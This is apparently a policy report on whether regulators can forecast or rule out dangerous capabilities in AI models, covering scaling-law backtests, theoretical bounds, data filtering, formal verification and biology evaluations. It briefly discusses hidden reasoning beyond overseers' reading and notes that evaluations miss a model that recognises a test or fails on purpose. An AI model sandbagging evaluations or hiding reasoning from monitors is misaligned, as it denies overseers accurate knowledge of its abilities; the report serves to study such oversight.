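Loss predicts capability more reliably when models are trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), cited by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have matching capabilities, even if their designs differ. But a regulator has to compare models from companies that use different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' rankings on six hard benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a further problem for Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a shared limit on training.

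Patel and colleagues got a correlation of 0.81 by replacing general loss with measures of how closely an AI model's predictions follow an expert's written solution. The method works because an AI model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the important steps when it reads them.

### How well benchmark forecasts have done

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered its predictions before training ended. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then fitted a curve to the results of AI models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

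OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger AI models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extended that trend to GPT-4 would have expected it to do badly.

More recent backtests in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) examine how far ahead a forecast can reach. The researchers used Pythia, a public family of AI models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They hid every model above a certain amount of training compute, fitted a curve to the rest and predicted the results of the largest model, which took about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP to train. They then repeated the exercise with other cut-offs. The tests were 128 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition maths problems from the MATH benchmark.

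On GSM8K, the forecasts were useful if the fitted AI models included one that used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted coefficients became unreliable. When a large enough model was included, the error was around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of this size would give a forecast of 47% or 54% for a true pass rate of 50%, and 3.7% or 6.7% for a true pass rate of 5%, which is a larger error relative to the rate.

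These figures are for one or a hundred attempts at each problem. For 10,000 attempts, the largest fitted model had to be closer to the target, within about one and a half orders of magnitude. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try many times.

If the same rule held for much larger AI models, forecasting the scores of a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would require results from a similar model trained on at least 10²³ FLOP. It would be reasonable to ask for such results from a developer that uses a scaling curve to contest its classification. But nobody knows whether the rule holds at that scale, because the target model in this backtest used about 460 times less compute than the threshold.

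Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made more accurate forecasts but extrapolated less far. The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean error was about 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

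Their formula goes directly from compute to the score:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α take different values for each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss first and then the score combines the errors of two fitted curves. Their result shows that benchmark scores can be quite predictable when one team controls the data, the design and the ratio of tokens to weights. However, a factor of 6.7 is smaller than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, and rival companies use different training methods.

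Forecasters can also predict later scores from the early part of a training run. Patel and colleagues did this with their measures based on expert solutions, and roughly halved the error of existing methods when predicting scores over an 18-fold increase in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to make the forecasts. Given the first 20% of a run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual logistic (S-shaped) curve.

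The researchers gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the actual future loss, so all of its error came from predicting the score from the loss. Its error was also about four times larger for unfamiliar families of AI models than for new runs of familiar ones. The neural network handled unfamiliar models better and gave a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. A regulator could use such a range to set a safety margin, but only once training was under way.

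A forecast also has to assume a level of elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) backtested six methods on 38 AI models from a public leaderboard. It then forecast early-2026 success rates on SWE-bench Verified, where AI agents fix faults in real software: 55% for agents with simple supporting software and 85% with stronger elicitation. This 30-point difference is far larger than the mean errors in the backtests above.

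### Predicting from other AI models' scores

Most of these backtests used a series of AI models that one team had trained. Regulators seldom have access to such a series, but they can look up the scores of many unrelated models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) built scaling laws from such scores. It applied principal component analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying quantities behind a large table of results, to scores from 77 public models in 21 families. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The first, which resembles general ability, explained nearly 80%. The second gave more weight to reasoning, and the third to programming.

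Within each family, general ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the ability, and θ and ν are numbers that differ between model families. Two companies can therefore use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability, even though both models fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Ruan and colleagues then predicted performance on harder tasks from the underlying abilities, without using compute. From the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps.

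This approach works even if a company keeps its training compute secret, as long as someone can test the AI model. It is less clear what the underlying abilities are. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main component mostly reflects the AI model's size and that the method fits too closely to the benchmarks it started from. Kearns built an alternative that separates size from ability and found that it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately.

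Researchers can also put different benchmarks on a common scale and extrapolate the trend over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that the best AI models were improving by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It called its three-year forecast naive because compute could grow more slowly or AI could speed up research. Such an index could also help a regulator define the frontier, as Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU.

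These methods mostly predict how well an AI model will typically do. For a law on dangerous capabilities, how well the model could do after competent tuning matters more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to this. It uses scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including many fine-tuned versions of the same originals, to estimate the score that 98% of models would not exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. This attainable score follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and it rises more steadily than the scores of models with no training after pretraining.

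The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The last column shows whether a curve fitted to AI models from one period still fit those released in the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less so in the earliest period |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
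| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

For the four stable benchmarks, the share of later AI models that stayed under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, more than the intended 2% of later models beat the curve. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the scores that AI models with 13 billion weights could reach at different dates. Between the start and end of the period, these rose from about 3% to 94% on the hard maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this gain may have come from training on more data, which takes more compute even if the number of weights stays the same. Still, a legislator who had concluded from the early results that 13 billion weights were too few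 for hard maths would have been badly wrong within four years.

The attainable score is the closest this research comes to an upper bound, but by design about 2% of AI models exceed it, and these could be the dangerous ones. The curve also reflects only methods that developers have already tried, and the researchers accept that a new method could raise it. They tested whether each curve held over time only within the range of compute used to fit it. The results therefore show that some curves hold from one period to the next, but not that they hold for much larger training runs.

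### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

A regulator with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would still have to work out what the AI model could do outside the test. There is little public data on how compute relates even to the ability to do practical work. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined records for 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. One of its measures of practical ability was the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

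Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute, too few to establish a reliable law. There was no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. Costa notes that developers may have much fuller private records.

Changes to a test can also distort a trend. METR revised its time horizon test, and Costa compared the results of seven AI systems on both versions. On the line fitted to those results, a fourfold difference between two systems' time horizons on the old version corresponds to a difference of about 5.3 times on the new one. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjusting them would get the rate of progress wrong.

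Time horizons mostly measure useful software work, so estimating danger from them takes a further step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes one. Researchers would first run trials with people to measure uplift, which is how much better an AI model makes people at a harmful task. They would then fit a predictive model that estimates uplift from cheaper benchmark tests. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams, and for cyberattacks they might combine general coding tests with exercises in exploiting software flaws. Evaluators could then reserve the trials for spot checks and for AI models whose predicted uplift crossed a set threshold. This would save months of work on each new version, but nobody has shown that the forecasts would be accurate.

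The existing backtests also tend to leave out the skills that would be hardest to forecast. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast required every AI model to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. Both choices make statistical sense, since fitting a curve requires some successes. But smaller AI models may all lack a particular dangerous ability. If every earlier model failed to break into a well-defended network, their scores would all be zero and could not be used to predict when a model would first succeed.

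Measures based on expert solutions might give an earlier signal, because they can detect progress before an AI model solves anything. Patel and colleagues tested them on maths, science, general knowledge and programming. To use them for weapons or cyberattacks, evaluators would need written attempts at the dangerous tasks by human experts or strong AI models. Some attempts could be incorrect, since the researchers included ones that reached wrong answers, but any that worked would be hazardous to keep.

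There appears to be no published backtest of predictions of dangerous capabilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* comes fairly close because it also tested 17 AI models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but its backtest used general leaderboard scores, so it does not show how well the methods predict hacking. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large AI models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Three years later, Costa similarly asked forecasters to fix their data and scoring rules in advance so that others could check the predictions against what happened.

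## Can theory prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability?

No theory can yet prove that a general-purpose AI model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator who wants to exempt a model needs an upper bound on what it can do, which neither scaling laws nor failed tests can supply on their own. Researchers have derived upper bounds from how AI models compute, how much they can store and what their training data left out, but the conditions behind each bound tend not to hold in ordinary use. Other researchers accept that a model may be dangerous and try to prove that its outputs will do no harm.

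### Limits on what a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that send their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. A single pass therefore cannot carry out a million steps that each depend on the one before.

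*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on an earlier theorem about transformers that answer immediately after reading their input. Such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. The theorem assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as working out whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.

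The limit lifts when the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here n is the length of the input, and CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) intermediate steps. The left side means that transformers can solve anything a simple idealised computer can solve in t(n) steps. The right side means that they cannot solve anything that needs much more than t(n) units of memory. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows as a polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reaches a similar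 result using a different method.

The remaining bound is of little use to a regulator, because it rules out only what ordinary computers can't do efficiently either. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, under somewhat idealised assumptions about the design. Training might never find those weights, but a regulator can't rely on that to set an upper bound on a model's abilities.

A regulator could instead consider AI models that answer without a chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks, no transformer answering this way can exceed a certain accuracy on long inputs, however it was trained. One such task is to work out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects, with each shuffle drawn from a set of 60. Without a chain, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers using chains solved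 the task at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chains. Erasing the chain also lowered larger reasoning models' scores on competition maths by 52 to 82 percentage points, but nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, so this test result doesn't establish a limit.

These theorems concern very long inputs and may not apply at the lengths people use. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related bound would first apply to Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer AI model, when the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 10³⁴ digits. At ordinary lengths, Kurtulush found that making the model answer without written reasoning lowered its score on the GSM8K maths problems from 91% to 23%. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 90.5% either way. Forbidding written reasoning would therefore do little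 to reduce a danger that comes from recalling facts.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a bound with actual numbers. The Google DeepMind researchers count the longest series of dependent operations that an AI model can perform between outputs that people can read. A multiplication adds one step, and a sum of n numbers adds log₂ n, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, reading T tokens, the result is

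depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662 steps, compared with 4,490 for the version with a billion weights. Anyone who knows the design can calculate the figure before training starts. But it limits hidden reasoning rather than ability, and nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan would take. The limit also depends on people being able to understand the written tokens. If the model reasons in numerical states instead of words, the limit rises steeply, and if it keeps an unreadable memory between sessions, there is no limit.

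### Limits on what a model can store

An AI model can't recall more information than its weights hold. A billion weights stored at 8 bits each hold at most 8 billion bits, whatever the training method. If a regulator knew how many bits a dangerous body of knowledge takes up, it could declare that any model whose weights hold fewer bits does not contain that knowledge.

The practical limit seems to be lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

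*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and measured how much better the trained models could compress those strings. The total saving stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different set-up with random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per weight. The table applies each figure to a model with a billion weights.

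| Basis | Bits per weight | Capacity of a model with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 0.78 billion bits (98 megabytes) |
| Invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2 billion bits (250 megabytes) |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes) |
| Strict ceiling for 8-bit weights | 8 | 8 billion bits (1 gigabyte) |

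The last row is a proof, and the others are measurements. Morris and colleagues list capacities only for AI models with at most 7 million weights, so applying their figure to a model with a billion weights extrapolates it almost 150-fold.

Even the lower capacity figures are far too high to rule out that a model has memorised a weapons manual. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits a word. At that rate, a 100,000-word technical manual contains about 70,000 bits, and an AI model with a capacity of 2 billion bits could store roughly 29,000 such manuals. If a weapons manual were a hundred times denser than the average text, hundreds would still fit. The bound can show that a small model hasn't memorised all of the scientific literature, but regulators rarely worry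 about that.

The bound fails altogether for a model with search tools, which needs to store only how to search and how to use what it finds. A user can also paste a document into the prompt. Nor does the bound rule out skills. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers without having seen the sum before, because it has learned a general method, which may take up very little space.

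### Missing training data

A developer can also argue that an AI model lacks an ability because its training data excluded the necessary material. The argument works only if the ability depends on that material, filtering removed all of it, the model can't infer it from other text, and nobody supplies it later.

Experiments with filtered training data have given encouraging results on knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that AI models trained without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, kept their general abilities but did badly on questions that stood in for knowledge of biological threats. They still did badly after researchers tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026),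 filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. The paper also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made the models worse at predicting the unwanted material. They used medical text as the test case. An attacker trying to bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as with filtering alone.

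These results show that filtering increases the computation an attack requires, but the total may still be small. Under the 6 × P × D rule, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One A100 chip at full speed would finish in about 11 hours. If the attacker needed 20 times as much computation, the chip would take about nine days. A regulator can conclude that the filter withstood an attack of the size tested, but not that it would withstand one by a well-funded laboratory.

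Filtering is also easier for some dangers than for others. Instructions for growing a pathogen are a fairly distinct kind of text, whereas much of the skill of hacking is ordinary programming, which developers want their AI models to learn. Like the memory bound, the argument fails once a model can search the internet for what the filter removed.

### Proving that outputs are safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design that would allow the AI model to be dangerous as long as its outputs reach the world only after a check. The design has three parts:

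- A world model, which is a mathematical theory of the AI's surroundings (and not an AI model in the sense used here), predicts what would follow from any output.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model, and gives a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI model manages an electricity grid and proposes to reroute power. The world model predicts the load on each line, and the specification requires the chance of overheating to stay below one in a million. If the verifier can't show that the plan meets this requirement, the system doesn't carry it out.

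The world model can be imprecise if it errs on the side of caution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, explains that a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ.

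A harder problem is that nobody may know which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound on harm for this case. They start with a set of hypotheses about the world, give each a prior probability and update these as evidence arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. A guardrail can therefore keep every hypothesis above that level and assume the worst of them:

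P(harm) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any remaining hypothesis

If the true hypothesis started with a prior of at least 1 in 1,000 and the regulator accepts a 1% chance that the bound fails, the guardrail keeps every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. If the most pessimistic of these gives an action a 3% chance of causing harm, the bound is 3%. The bound fails if the true hypothesis was never in the set. A very broad set may include a far-fetched hypothesis that predicts harm from almost anything, and the guardrail would block useful actions as a result. Real systems would also have to approximate the probabilities, which weakens the guarantee.

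In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification, which checks a design by proof, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proofs did not cover the rest. Proofs about biology would be much harder. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A buyer would also have trouble confirming that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

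Supporters reply that Dickson asks for more than they promise. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now leads on science and technology for a British programme based on the proposal, notes that a specification can allow some probability of harm. The co-author suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. The rule would forbid some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers biological proofs of this general kind far beyond the state of the art, partly because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

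Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with proof in mind. Another commenter accepted that a program could come with a proof that it meets its specification, but argued that its harmless-looking requests might still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might touch. This is the most damaging objection for a law on dangerous capabilities, because an AI model's ability to cause harm depends on the weaknesses of everything around it.

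The co-author concedes much of this in the response, describing the approach as suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains, but unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. Chatbots are built on the general-purpose AI models that current laws mainly address. Tegmark nevertheless suggests in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. If legislators applied that rule to today's general-purpose AI models and accepted only proofs, they would in effect ban those models.

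### What researchers have built

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because commercial AI was improving so fast that it would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers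 timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its focus has therefore moved from controlling AI outputs to strengthening the systems that an AI model might attack. This approach has a good precedent in an earlier American military research programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

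Writing proofs about software used to take too much work for most programs, but AI is changing that. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does. A regulator doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check every step.

However, the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It can confirm a car's braking distance for a given grip, but not that the road is free of ice. According to Ammann, trust rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Proofs that are easy to produce may add to this work, since a company could submit thousands of them, each with its own assumptions.

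### What a regulator could use now

None of these bounds would justify exempting a general-purpose AI model from dangerous-capability testing if the model can write out its reasoning and use tools. Some could still support narrower rules.

The limit on hidden reasoning is the most useful for setting a trigger. A regulator could ask developers to calculate the opaque serial depth of each new design and report any large increase. This would draw attention, before training, to designs whose reasoning people can no longer read. A ban at any particular depth would be hard to justify, because there is no known link between depth and danger.

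The memory bound could help a regulator check what a company discloses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies the bound in reverse, estimating a closed AI model's size from how many facts it can reproduce. If a model reproduces far more facts without search tools than its declared size should allow, the regulator has a reason to question the company.

Filtering makes most sense for AI models with downloadable weights, because their developers can't rely on monitoring users or withdrawing the model. A regulator could require a developer to state how much fine-tuning the filter withstood, what data the attackers used and what the attack cost. The regulator should treat the filter as a safeguard whose strength has been measured, and test the model again with search tools switched on.

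Formal proof is already practical for some of the equipment around an AI model. A regulator could require a formally verified core for the software that confines an AI agent, or for the access controls that protect a model's weights. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that its control software refuses every sequence on a fixed list. Inspectors would still have to check that the list is complete and that nobody has tampered with the machine, because the proof would not show either.

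## What can dangerous-capability evaluations show, and what can they not rule out?

When an AI model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, the result puts an upper bound on how often it would succeed at the same tasks under the same conditions. It does not show what the model could do on other tasks or with better elicitation. Developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the results are inconclusive. Anthropic has applied safeguards to several AI models because it could not rule out that they had a dangerous ability.

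### One evaluation from start to finish

Leading developers publish a system card with a new AI model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, includes an evaluation of whether the model could help create new biological or chemical weapons.

The evaluation starts from a threat scenario in which a well-funded team wants to develop and use a new weapon, and its main obstacle is that very few people in the world have the expertise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore sets a capability threshold, CB-2, which an AI model crosses if it can replace one of those specialists throughout the project. The choice of threshold relies on a theory of how the harm would come about. If the main obstacle were materials or equipment, a model could cross the threshold without adding much danger.

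The evaluators then need tasks that require specialist skills, such as designing biological sequences, predicting what they will do and judging which plans are worth pursuing. Having the model make a weapon would be unsafe, so the evaluators use harmless proxy tasks. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics based one on RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. The model had to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Because the sequences are unpublished, the model could not have learned the answers in training.

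To elicit the model's capabilities, Anthropic gave it scientific software, a graphics processor, a million tokens and two hours of tool use, and ran it eight times. In a second version of the test, the model also received eight graded reports by an earlier Claude model and had 24 hours and two million tokens. In other tests, where the model might have refused to help, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards.

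Dyno graded the results by the same standard it had used for 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. The prediction score was a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the predicted order matches the true order exactly. The design score was the true score of the best sequence the model proposed. Anthropic set one bar at the 75th percentile of the human results and another at the best human result. On average, Mythos 5.1 cleared the lower bar for both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human prediction score.

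The last step is to compare the results with the threshold. Anthropic regards success on the RNA task as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it proposed overoptimistic plans, made mistakes that only an expert would catch and rarely had original ideas. None of the numerical bars corresponds to CB-2 itself, so an outsider can check whether the model cleared each bar but not what result would have put it over the threshold.

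### Benchmarks, agent tasks, red-teaming and trials

Anthropic also has a lower threshold, CB-1, for AI models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. The table gives Mythos 5.1's results on the automated tests for both thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Anthropic's bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
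| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Designing DNA that gets past synthesis companies' screening | CB-1 | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human results | Cleared |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Cleared |

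Automated benchmarks, such as the virology questions, are cheap and easy to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on these questions, but that does not show that it could run a laboratory or teach a beginner to run one.

Agent tasks, such as the two long virology tasks, are closer to real work but harder to score. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because its automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might work.

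Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to plan something harmful with the AI model's help, can expose faults that an automatic grader misses. Anthropic's experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it 0. With so few experts, replacing one of them could change the result considerably.

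The fourth method, an uplift trial, compares people who have the AI model with similar people who do not. It is the only one of the four that directly measures how much difference the model makes to its users, but a good trial takes months and many participants.

An exercise can measure a model's uplift only if it compares performance with and without the model. Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist who had a doctorate and an expert in using language models, and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish these teams' plans from the others', which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not show how well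 they would have done without it.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose an AI model attempts a task n times and fails every time. If its true probability of success is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

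The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is accurate for large n but too high for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes this would allow in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker using it would have an even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts, and a 95% chance after about 100. This matters more for tasks like finding a software flaw, where an attacker can try repeatedly with little effort and needs to succeed only once, than for tasks where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

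Anthropic ran each AI model eight times on its automated CB-2 tests. Those tests give graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. If they had been pass-or-fail and a model had failed all eight times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%.

The attempts must also be independent. If a faulty tool makes the model fail once, the same fault will probably make it fail a hundred times, so the extra attempts add almost no evidence. Reusing a few tasks causes a similar problem. Ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks make 100 attempts but cover only ten tasks. If the model solves none of them, the formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of similar tasks it could solve. This bound also assumes that the testers picked the ten tasks at random from the kind of task that worries the regulator.

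More attempts cannot correct for poor elicitation. The bound covers only the tasks, tools, prompts and further training that the testers used. No number of extra runs with the first set-up would have predicted GPT-4 Turbo's jump in performance on software flaws once it had better supporting software. The calculation also does not account for an AI model that recognises the test or fails on purpose.

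A regulator could therefore ask developers to report the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of attempts, and to show whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped adding time, tokens or tools. If scores were still rising, the result is a poor guide to what a better-funded user could achieve.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer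 of 2025.

The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

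Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

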